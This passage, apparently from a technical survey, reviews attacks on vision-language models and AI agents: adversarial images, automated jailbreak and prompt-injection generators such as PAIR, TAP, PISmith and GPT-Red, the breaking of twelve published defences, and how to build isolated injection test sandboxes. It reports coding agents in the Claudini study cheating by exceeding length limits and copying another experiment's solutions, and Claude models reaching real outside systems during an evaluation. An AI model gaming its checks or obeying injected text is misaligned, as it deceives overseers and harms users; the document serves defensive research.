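| Fooling (direct rating) | 84.8 → 88.3 | 81.0 → 94.0 |

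The largest gain, 35.6 points, results partly from the design, because MGSIA includes a question like the one in VQAScore. It also generates its other questions with DSG's method. The direct ratings better test whether the attack works under a different scoring method. They rose by 11.2 to 13.0 points on Qwen but by only 0.7 to 4.0 on LLaVA.

Ordinary noise and blur raised scores by less than a point, so image damage alone did not cause the increases. A simple typographic attack, writing the prompt faintly across the picture, raised LLaVA's VQAScore by 7.9 points but Qwen's by only 0.6. Wang, Pang and colleagues warn that such attacks could distort public rankings of image generators or the reward signals used to train them.

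### Robust encoders and other defences

Since many attacks go through the image encoder, developers can try to make that part robust. In 2024, Christian Schlarmann and colleagues adapted adversarial training to CLIP's encoder in a method that needs no labels:

minimise over E the average of [ max over δ of ‖E(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖² ]

E₀ is the original encoder and E is the new one. Training keeps E's vector for an attacked picture close to E₀'s vector for the clean picture. If training succeeds, the language model receives almost the same input with or without the attack. The developer can replace E₀ with E in an existing vision-language model without retraining the language model.

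As with robust image classifiers, adversarial training takes extra computation and worsens results on ordinary pictures, particularly when the perturbation budget is large. Schlarmann's group trained with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, but the recent attacks on closed models use 16/255, so the protection may not extend to those attacks.

None of BLIP-2's 2,205 answers changed in Liu and Lao's tests. The model compresses each picture into 32 vectors before the language model receives it, and Liu and Lao suggest that this bottleneck may filter out the perturbation. They also suggest that AnyAttack's generator or a reduction in image size may have removed it beforehand. The bottleneck alone is unlikely to explain the result, because in the privacy experiment Bai and colleagues optimised pictures directly against BLIP-2 with the same budget and changed 93.1% of its answers to private questions.

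Simple image processing has not stopped these attacks either. When Sun and colleagues changed the brightness and contrast of their adversarial images, the attack on CLIP still had a high success rate, though the rate dropped moderately after the contrast change. This was an easy test for the attack, since neither change was designed to remove adversarial perturbations. A stronger defence would also need to be tested against attacks adapted to it.

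Robust encoders are unlikely to stop readable instructions, because they are meant to preserve what is visible in an image, including words. A developer could extract the text and check it with the same filter used for typed requests, but the filter might then block harmless documents that discuss a dangerous subject. Some providers already appear to block many attacks before the model's reply reaches the user. In tests by Gallivanone and colleagues, the Claude models returned empty replies much more often than the GPT and Gemini models, and each empty reply counted as a failed attack. A model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of 0%, so readers also need to know the share of legitimate requests that the system still answers.

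## Language models as attackers, 2022 to 2026

Greedy Coordinate Gradient and the other text attacks described so far change a text a few letters, words or tokens at a time. A language model can write a whole message, read the target's reply and write a better message. It needs only black-box access because it uses the reply as feedback. By 2026, developers used language models both to test their agents and to generate attacks for training those agents.

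### From test questions to tree search

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to write questions for another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier to check the replies for offensive content. They found tens of thousands of offensive replies, far more than people could have found by writing questions themselves. They tried several ways of producing the questions, from asking a model for some to training it with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it when the chatbot's reply was offensive. Training made the questions more effective but less varied, and lack of variety has remained a problem for trained attackers since.

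An attacking model that writes each question independently cannot use the failed ones to improve later ones. PAIR, by Patrick Chao and colleagues, is one of two methods from late 2023 that use failed attempts. The attacking model proposes a text, receives the target's reply and a score from a judge model, and revises the text. The paper's title refers to jailbreaks in twenty queries, whereas Greedy Coordinate Gradient uses 256,000 for one string. The difference in computation is smaller, because each PAIR query requires a complete reply from the target and also runs the attacking and judge models.

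Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), by Anay Mehrotra and colleagues, follows several ideas at once because a single conversation can get stuck on a bad one. In each round, the attacking model writes several revisions of each text, the judge scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring ones for the next round. If it keeps three texts and requests four revisions of each, it chooses three of twelve candidates each round. The result depends on the judge, because the program might drop a low-scoring text that would have led to a good one two rounds later.

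Both methods start from scratch on every task. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a search can take hundreds of runs of the target agent per task. That is acceptable for a test, but it takes too much compute to produce thousands of training examples. A trained attacker, like the perturbation networks for images, is trained once and then generates each new attack with little compute.

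### Reward, and what happens without it

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, write the goal of such training as:

maximise over φ the average of r( M(x ⊕ p), g ), where the attacking model π_φ writes p

M is the target model with its defence, x is the user's request plus some outside data, and x ⊕ p is the same input with the attacker's injection p inserted into the data. The attacker's goal is g, and the reward r is 1 if the target does what g requires and 0 otherwise.

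The usual training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the attacker write a group of candidates for the same task and compares them with each other. Each candidate gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − r̄ ) / σ

Here r̄ is the average and σ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The program then adjusts the attacker's weights to make candidates with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight candidates succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58.

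If all eight attempts in a group fail, they receive the same reward and the attacker learns nothing from them, a problem known as sparse reward. If an untrained attacker beats a strong defence once in a hundred attempts, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success. Developers who train models on mathematics can start with easy problems, but here the defence determines the difficulty. RL-Hammer, a method by Yuxin Wen and colleagues, addresses this by training against an undefended model and a defended one together, so that some attacks succeed from the beginning. Yin and colleagues found that it still did poorly on difficult benchmarks, perhaps because success against an undefended model does not reliably predict success against a defended one.

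When successes are rare, the attacker learns to imitate the few texts that happened to work. Its texts become more alike, and it becomes less likely to find other texts that work. Eventually nearly all candidates in a group are the same, so they succeed or fail together, and training stops. Researchers call this mode collapse, or entropy collapse when they measure it by how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

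PISmith counters it with a bonus for varied output. The bonus applies only when variety has fallen below a threshold, because a permanent bonus would push the attacker towards random, incoherent text. It is larger when few attacks succeed. PISmith also gives rare successes extra weight. Without that weight, a single success among ten candidates has an advantage of 3 and each failure has an advantage of −0.33, so the nine failures together count for as much as the success, although each failure shows only that one wording didn't work. Yin and colleagues tested eight defences on 13 sets of tasks and report that none both resisted their attacker and kept the model fully useful. PISmith also had higher success rates than the seven other attacks they tried.

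An attacker can also earn reward without defeating the defence. In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues scored attacks by the probability of a certain phrase in the target's reply. The attacker learned to repeat a string many times. Its score rose only because language models have a known tendency to echo repeated text, so the result was not evidence about the defence being tested.

### Twelve defences broken

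That experiment was part of the broadest re-test of language-model defences so far. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the attacks they expected to work best from four kinds: gradient search, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and attacks written by people.

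The table gives the highest reported success rate for an automated attack on each defence. The four filters were protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside data | Search | Above 95% |
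| RPO | Adds an optimised instruction | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters the input | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters the input | Search | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters the input | Search | 71% |
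| Model Armor | Filters the input | Search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks for a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time | Search | 95% |

The last two defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel first gives a model the outside data and asks it to ignore the data and repeat a secret key. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the data has probably taken control of it. The trained attacker found texts that passed this check and still changed the task the target performed. It did badly at first, but improved quickly after finding a few texts that partly worked.

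The MELON defence runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a harmless request to summarise. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call must have come from the data. The search succeeded in 76% of cases without a description of MELON, because some of its texts happened to work only in the first run. With a full description, it learned to produce such texts deliberately and succeeded in 95% of cases.

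The three training-based defences failed in much the same way as image classifiers trained on weak attacks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that only training with attacks optimised against the current model, as in Mądry's method, has produced meaningful robustness, and that this robustness covers only the kinds of attack used in training.

### What the static tests had missed

The search attack keeps its best texts in a grid, sorted by length and by how much they differ from others, so that one successful style can't crowd out the rest. Without the second model's scores, the program would receive only a success or failure result for each attack, so its search would be random until the first success.

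Nasr and colleagues ran this search on 80 AgentDojo test cases, using at most 800 queries per case, and compared it with a fixed attack text from AgentDojo. The table shows attack success rates (in per cent) against two target models and the share of ordinary user tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed.

| Defence | Fixed text, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed text, GPT-5 Mini | Search, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
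|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 58 |

GPT-5 Mini never followed the fixed text, even without a defence. Anyone who tested it with a filter could therefore have credited the filter for a perfect score on the standard test. But the search succeeded in 75% of the same cases. On Gemini, PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it also nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed.

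The researchers write that Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching made models no more robust. That seems too strong for GPT-5 Mini, since the rate fell from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting. Results of this search vary a lot from run to run, but a 28-point drop on 80 cases is large. The researchers expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini reliably, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

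### People against the search

More than 500 people took part in the competition, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They beat every challenge, usually without knowing which defence, if any, they faced. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could attempt most challenges and the search had a single run. Three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two more combinations than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. A good automated attack was therefore roughly comparable with one determined person, but less successful than a large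 group.

The share of individual submissions that succeeded was much lower, and it is a poor measure of a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it, but Spotlighting probably didn't make the model easier to attack. The people submitting attacks differed in skill, persistence and number of attempts, and each comparison used only one pair of tasks.

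### How much computing power to allow

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence works at all, and did not try to measure how hard it is to break. This is their reply to defenders who might object that nobody has unlimited computing power, and that a defence is good enough if it makes attacks require a lot of computation. Security researchers have long assumed an attacker who knows the system and has enough resources, so that a test measures the defence and not the limits of one particular attacker. Their standard allows defences that rest on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but only if breaking them takes more computation than current technology can supply.

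Their own figures weaken the objection further. When the search succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries to reach the first success, depending on the model and the defence. It usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries. Each query costs money because it involves running an agent and at least one other large model, but a criminal who expects to steal money could easily afford this.

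The reply settles what a developer may call robust. It is less helpful to a company deciding whether a filter is worth buying, because that depends on who is likely to attack and how much effort they will make. Nasr's group accept that filters can stop careless or unsophisticated attackers. They leave to later work the question of how few resources an attack as strong as theirs would need.

### Coding agents that improve attack algorithms

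A language model can also write the program that searches for attacks, rather than writing the attacks itself. *Claudini* gave coding agents more than 30 published algorithms of the Greedy Coordinate Gradient type, along with their results. In each round, an agent proposed a new variant, wrote the code, ran it within a fixed amount of computation and studied the outcome. The agents didn't need approval for each step, but the researchers could intervene.

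The agents worked on the artificial problem of making three small open models output random token sequences. The researchers then used the resulting algorithms, without further changes by the agents, against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger model from a different family trained to resist prompt injection. The attacker's string had to make the model print one harmless word instead of an answer. The best new algorithm succeeded on 100% of the 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best published algorithm after automatic tuning. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the best new algorithm reached 92%. The agents' algorithms also outperformed published ones against a model that screens messages for safety.

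The gain came mostly from combining known techniques and adjusting their settings. An agent given all the published methods reduced the loss on its practice problem to 0.12, while the same agent starting from Greedy Coordinate Gradient alone, with internet access, reached only 2.12. The few ideas that seemed new were ways to get a stalled search moving again, for example by changing some tokens at random.

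The agents also cheated. When one ran out of real improvements, it lengthened the attack string beyond the permitted limit and tried many random starting points until one gave a good score. This lowered the loss on the practice targets but didn't help on new ones, so it was essential to test on targets the agents had never seen. Another agent found a second experiment running on the same machines, looked up its solutions and began to build on them, so the researchers stopped the run and went back to an earlier point.

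The researchers propose attacks of this sort as the minimum that any new defence should survive. The attacks require the model's gradients, so outsiders can't run the test on a commercial model. They also don't replace an attack designed for one particular defence. *Claudini* cites AutoAdvExBench, in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked agents to break published defences for image classifiers. The best agents succeeded on 75% of practice exercises but only 21% of defences from real research.

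### Training attacker and defender together

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is the largest attacker of this kind that a developer has described. OpenAI trained it with about as much computation as it had used for reinforcement learning on recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI had earlier trained models in a similar way to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. Eric Wallace, who led the 2019 work on universal triggers, is first author on the paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026).

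Training takes the form of self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks improve together. Each round goes as follows:

1. The program picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to send out simulated private data.
2. It also picks the one place the attacker may edit, for example a single search result, the body of an email or an unimportant file.
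3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies what happened and revises it, then submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules of the scenario. A rejected attack earns no reward.
5. The program inserts a valid attack and lets the defender continue its work.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
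7. The program updates both models.

The second and fourth steps keep the attacks realistic. A stranger can write a web page that an agent will read, but can't change how the agent's search tool works or edit the user's own configuration files. If the program rewarded attacks that made such changes, GPT-Red would learn them, and the defender would learn to resist attacks that never happen. The limit on where the attacker may write serves the same purpose as a perturbation budget for images.

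As in Mądry's adversarial training, the defender keeps changing, so an attack that works at first may later stop working. Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate fall each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recover as the attacker found another. In a smaller experiment, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against a fixed one.

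Early versions of GPT-Red with a single defender often ended up using only one style of attack. Adding defenders with different strengths helped, because no single style worked on all of them. After one run against nine defenders, the researchers tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that GPT-Red had learned to look for weaknesses specific to the model it was attacking.

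An untrained attacking model also succeeded more often when it could read its earlier results than when it used the same number of queries on independent attempts. This advantage grew with the number of queries.

### GPT-Red and human testers

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the post that announced the system of that name, compared it with people on scenarios from a public prompt injection competition, which OpenAI had rebuilt internally with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people on 13%. GPT-5.5, the model from which GPT-Red was developed, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without trying it out. It did much better when it could practise on the defender, and GPT-Red did better still, so both practice and training contributed to the result.

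The 13% is very different from the result of the competition run by Nasr's group, where people beat every challenge. Different ways of counting success probably explain much of the gap. Nasr's group counted a challenge as beaten if anyone succeeded, while Wallace and colleagues report an average attack success rate, which suggests that the 13% reflects a typical human attack and not the best one. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it would never generate.

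GPT-Red also attacked a working system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. In ten other tasks, the attacker had to get data out of a coding agent. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-Red kept making progress after GPT-5.5 stopped.

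### What GPT-5.6 gained from the attacks

OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. Earlier versions had supplied attacks for previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the post. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 in several of OpenAI's tests.

| Attacks | Success rate on GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
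| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Below 4% |
| Attacks written by people in the competition | 0% |
| Injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | Below 10% |
| Strong attacks, tasks and domains kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

The improvement over older models is large. Injections that imitate the model's reasoning had worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. The last row of the table measures how GPT-5.6 handles unfamiliar attacks. For part of that test, the researchers sorted GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out whole sets of tasks and everything to do with coding agents. Some of the remaining failures may be labelling errors, which the researchers say affect all of these tests. Even so, the 0.05% figure alone greatly overstates how well the model copes with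 unfamiliar attacks.

OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce GPT-5.6's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests. All these figures are OpenAI's own measurements. The company keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals can't use it, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. Several of the tests used attacks from GPT-Red, which GPT-5.6 had been trained to resist. The attacks written by people are independent of GPT-Red, but they are a fixed set, and Nasr's results show that a good score on a fixed set can be weak evidence of robustness. Tests by an independent team using its own adaptive attack would provide much better evidence.

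### When more attacks make a weaker defence

In November 2026, Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents had become easier to hijack after training on a larger collection of attacks. The study behind the report, PIPETTE, by He and colleagues, used two attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to collect successful injections against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

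| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate while collecting attacks | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Tasks hijacked after training, under the strongest new attack | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

PISmith was a much better attacker, but its attacks produced the weaker defence. The difference of eight tasks out of 40 could be partly luck, and the tasks were not typical, because the researchers had chosen ones on which simple attacks already worked against the untrained model. Still, the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried.

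He and colleagues attribute the result at least partly to mode collapse. An attacker that has found one effective strategy, such as convincing the agent that the user's task is already done, keeps using it. Both attackers include mechanisms to keep their output varied, but these measure variety in wording rather than strategy. An attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing a sentence or, as RL-Hammer's developers had noticed, by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such variations may learn to resist one strategy but remain vulnerable to others.

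PIPETTE rewards new strategies. It analyses successful attacks as combinations of a few recurring components, each meant to capture one way of overriding the user. The attacker gets a bonus on top of the ordinary reward when the components found so far can't reproduce a new attack, because that attack probably contains something new. Whether this works depends on how well the components match real differences in strategy.

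The other half of the method trains the defender. A single reward at the end of a task doesn't show which step went wrong, so an agent may learn that giving up is the safest response to anything suspicious. This stops the attack but fails the user, who still needs the harmless part of the data. PIPETTE gives feedback on individual tokens and trains the agent to check, before each action, whether it serves the user's request.

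On AgentDojo, ready-made injections then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models. Attackers that could revise their texts over about 250 tries hijacked between 0% and 10% of the 40 difficult tasks, depending on the model. According to Zorz, the trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks without an attack, slightly more than the original model's 61.86%. These are good results for models of this size, though again the method's developers measured them.

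### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Training makes an agent less likely to follow an injection, but some injections will still succeed. If the agent follows 0.05% of them, an attacker who sends 10,000 should expect about five successes. Another approach is to assume that outside data may take control of the model and to build the agent so that this does little harm.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides the agent's work between two models. The first reads only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps to take. The second can't call tools and only extracts the information the program needs from emails, web pages and other outside data. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks it against a security policy before calling a tool.

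Suppose a user asks the agent to find the latest invoice from a caterer and forward it to the accountant. The first model writes the program's steps before the second model reads the email. If the email contains a hidden instruction to send the user's contact list to a stranger, the second model may well be fooled, but it cannot send anything, and the program has no step that sends the contact list. An attacker therefore gains nothing by searching for more persuasive wording.

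The email can still cause harm within the planned steps, because the second model might extract the wrong amount or file. When an address or payment detail comes from outside data, safety depends on whether someone has written a policy that forbids its use.

Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and two similar designs because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. They don't consider such designs a complete solution, since the designs work only for some tasks and make an agent noticeably less useful. For example, an agent can't plan in advance if the user asks it to carry out whatever is on a to-do list, because the steps depend on data it hasn't seen. Nasr and colleagues recommend testing the designs on tasks like this, where the data has to influence what the agent does next.

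## Reusing a generator in a new sandbox, 2024 to 2026

Researchers have run most published attacks on agents in a few public sandboxes. A company testing its own agent has different tools, data and tasks, but it can keep the generator's search method and replace the parts that specify where the generator can insert text, define the attack's goal and check whether the attack succeeded. Image-attack libraries let testers reuse attacks on different classifiers in the same way, by putting each model in a wrapper. Agents take more work because the tester also has to supply a simulated environment for them to act in.

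### AgentDojo's four environments

Many of these tests use AgentDojo, the sandbox in which Nasr and colleagues ran their search attack and their competition. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four environments. A user task is an ordinary request, such as counting the day's appointments. An injection task is something the attacker wants, such as booking the most expensive hotel in Paris. The program pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment, which gives 629 test cases.

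| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (hotels, flights, restaurants) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

The number of cases has since passed 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Part of the growth comes from new injection tasks in Workspace, each of which adds 40 cases.

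An environment's state is a set of ordinary program objects. In Workspace these are an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, all filled with invented data. Each tool is a short function that reads or changes the state. Some texts, such as the body of an email, contain a placeholder where the program inserts the attack.

Every user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it. The attack program uses this list to find placeholders that the agent will see during the task. Without the list, an attack could fail because the agent never opened the email containing it.

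Each test case has two checks, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's. Both are ordinary code that can inspect the agent's reply and the sandbox's state. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model to judge the results or simulate the tools, because an injection that takes control of the agent might also take control of that model.

### What AgentDojo measures

AgentDojo reports the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes correctly under attack, and the attack success rate. The attack success rate can mislead without the other two. In the 2024 tests, a fixed attack text succeeded in 48% of cases against GPT-4o and 1% against Command R+. But GPT-4o completed 69% of user tasks without an attack, compared with 25% for Command R+, so the weaker model may have been unable to carry out many of the attacker's tasks.

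The choice of tasks can also make a defence look better than it is. One defence asked the model to choose the tools it needed before it read any outside data, then removed the others, which reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. This works well when the user's task only requires reading and the attacker's goal requires sending something. In 17% of cases, however, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. A tester who included only requests to summarise messages would miss this weakness.

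### How DoomArena separates attacks from environments

AgentDojo tests only tasks written for it. Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025) built *DoomArena*, a layer that adds attacks to other people's test environments. They connected it to τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and to BrowserGym, in which agents use websites.

The tester puts the original environment inside a wrapper, which DoomArena calls an attack gateway. The agent uses the wrapper exactly as it would use the environment. The wrapper passes on each of the agent's actions, collects the result and, if the result comes from a part that the attacker controls, adds the attack before returning it. A short configuration sets three things:

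- The attackable component is the part of the system that the attacker controls, such as a product catalogue, a web page or the user.
- The attack choice is the attack to use, usually from a library.
- The success filter is a test of whether the attacker got what they wanted, such as an unauthorised refund.

The first setting specifies the main part of the threat model. The attack contains no environment-specific code, so the tester can move it to another environment by writing a new wrapper and success filter.

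An attack that runs in a new environment may be much less effective there. Boisvert and colleagues tested pop-up windows with hidden instructions on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack succeeded in 88.5% of tasks on a copy of Reddit but in only 42.7% on a shopping site.

Boisvert and colleagues also report that the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2.7% to 39.1% when they replaced a malicious customer with a malicious catalogue. They present the rise as the effect of changing the threat model, but the first figure comes from airline tasks and the second from retail tasks, and the two tests also used different attacks, success filters and types of agent. The comparison therefore can't show how much the threat model mattered. The ranking of models also changed, with GPT-4o much easier to attack than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the airline test (29.3% against 2.7%) but slightly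 harder in the retail test (34.8% against 39.1%).

In another test, when GPT-4o checked the web agent's activity for attacks, the success rate of hidden instructions in advertising banners fell from 80.7% to 0%. The share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack also fell, from 11.4% to 0%, because the defence aborts a task whenever it detects an attack. An attacker could therefore still use the banners to stop the agent from working.

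### Isolating the test

Suppose a company wants to test an email assistant that can search, read, label and send messages, and the system's owner has given the tester permission. The tester's first job is to make sure that nothing the assistant does can reach a real person or system.

Telling a model that it is in a simulation does not isolate it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access. The test machines were connected because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner knew about. In three incidents, models reached the real systems of outside organisations, mostly while treating them as part of the exercise.

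Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, only six of which were involved. A tester who watched a few hundred runs would probably have noticed nothing, so testers need to check the connections too. Anthropic concludes that checking every path to the internet before the tests, and monitoring the logs during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Tests of hacking skill give a model much more reason to explore a network than an inbox does, but an email assistant with a live mail connection can message a stranger without any hacking skill.

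For the email test, the tester replaces the mail server with a simulated one that stores outgoing messages without delivering them. The sandbox gets no real passwords or access keys. If the assistant's language model runs on a provider's servers, the tester allows the connection to those servers and blocks all others. The tester then tries to reach an outside address using every tool and program in the sandbox, and starts the test only if all the attempts fail.

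The inbox should contain invented messages, because copies of real ones could expose private information to the model's provider or in the logs. Invented names also need checking, because in one of Anthropic's incidents the fictional company in the test had the same name as a real website. Addresses under domains reserved for examples avoid this problem.

### Connecting the generator to the inbox

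The tester next lists the content that an outsider could write. An outsider can choose the subject, body and attachments of an email they send, but can't edit the user's request, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions or the user's sent messages. If the assistant also reads calendar invitations from outside the company, those belong on the list too.

The generator may write only in the listed places. For each test case, the wrapper resets the inbox, inserts the generator's text into one incoming message, and gives the assistant the user's request. It then runs the assistant, applies the success check, and returns the permitted feedback to the generator.

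The table shows what would change if the tester had previously used the generator on a shopping agent.

| Part | Shopping agent | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker may write | Product reviews | Incoming messages |
| Harmless goal | Put a certain mug on the wish list | Put a blue label on the lunch menu |
| Success check | Contents of the wish list | Labels in the inbox |
| Feedback | Agent's reply and result of the check | Assistant's reply and result of the check |
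| Search method | Language model revises earlier texts | The same |

The table includes more feedback than a real attacker would usually get, since a stranger who sends an email usually can't see what the assistant tells the user. The tester may still allow it on the assumption that an attacker could practise on their own copy of the assistant. The report should state this assumption and the number of attempts.

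### Harmless goals and checks on the state

A blue label on an invented lunch menu harms nobody, but the assistant should not add one unless the user asks. The success check compares the inbox before and after the run:

success = 1 if the lunch menu has a blue label afterwards and had none before; otherwise 0

What the assistant says does not affect the result of this check. The assistant meets the goal if it adds the label, even without telling the user, but not if it only announces that it will.

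The label test shows how often the assistant follows an outsider's instructions, but because its goal is harmless, it may overstate how often the assistant would follow dangerous ones. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing a security code. The tester can reduce any overestimate by choosing goals that use the same tools as a dangerous action, such as sending a fixed, meaningless phrase to an invented address inside the sandbox.

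Before any attack, the tester runs the user tasks with ordinary text in the placeholders to see how many the assistant can complete and whether the success check reports an attack when there isn't one. The tester also gives the assistant each harmless goal as a direct request from the user, as AgentDojo does with its injection tasks. If the assistant can't add the label even when the user asks, the tester can't learn anything about its robustness from a failed attack.

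### Tuning on some tasks and reporting on others

A generator can overfit to its practice tasks, as the coding agents in *Claudini* did, so the tester should divide the tasks before starting. Forty user tasks and five harmless goals make 200 cases. If the generator practises on 20 of the user tasks, the other 20 leave 100 cases for the reported result. Reserving two of the goals as well would reduce this to 40 cases but would test whether the generator can handle new goals.

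A generator that searches separately for each case still has to query the assistant on the reported cases. With such a generator, the tester fixes the settings and the maximum number of queries in advance and doesn't change them after seeing the results.

If 30 of the 100 reported cases succeed, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 21% to 39%. The true uncertainty is larger, because many of the cases share a user task or a goal and tend to succeed or fail together.

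The tester then reads the logs of the successful cases to look for false positives. For example, the assistant may have labelled every message blue while sorting the inbox for the user, or the wrapper may have failed to restore the inbox after an earlier run. The tester also reads some of the failures, because a run that crashed before the assistant opened the email is not evidence of robustness.

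Even widely used tests contain such errors. The U.S. AI Safety Institute fixed bugs in AgentDojo's tasks and removed some low-quality ones when it made a modified version, *AgentDojo-Inspect*. It also added a terminal environment, to test whether an attacker can get an agent to run a program, and a connection to Inspect, the UK government's framework for testing language models.

Success rates also depend on what counts as a success. Nasr and colleagues' competition platform accepted an attack only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's. For their main results, they counted only the attacker's task, to match how they scored the automated attacks. Requiring both tasks makes sense for an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion, but the attacker's task is enough for one who needs to succeed only once.

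### Attacks made for the target

In January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how much difference it makes to adapt the attack. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the experiment, which targeted an agent that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most robust models on AgentDojo.

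CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks using a random selection of AgentDojo's Workspace user tasks, then tested the attacks on the rest. The strongest attack included in AgentDojo succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest new one in 81%.

The testers developed the new attacks only in the Workspace environment, but the attacks also worked in Travel, Slack and Banking. CAISI infers that an attacker may succeed without detailed knowledge of the environment. The experiment supports this for one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in four environments built by the same researchers. It did not test the attacks on other models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current ones.

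### Twenty-five attempts

CAISI also looked separately at five injection tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a long series of steps ending in a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57%, but some tasks succeeded much more often than others. The average is a poor measure of the danger because it gives a harmless email the same weight as a stolen file.

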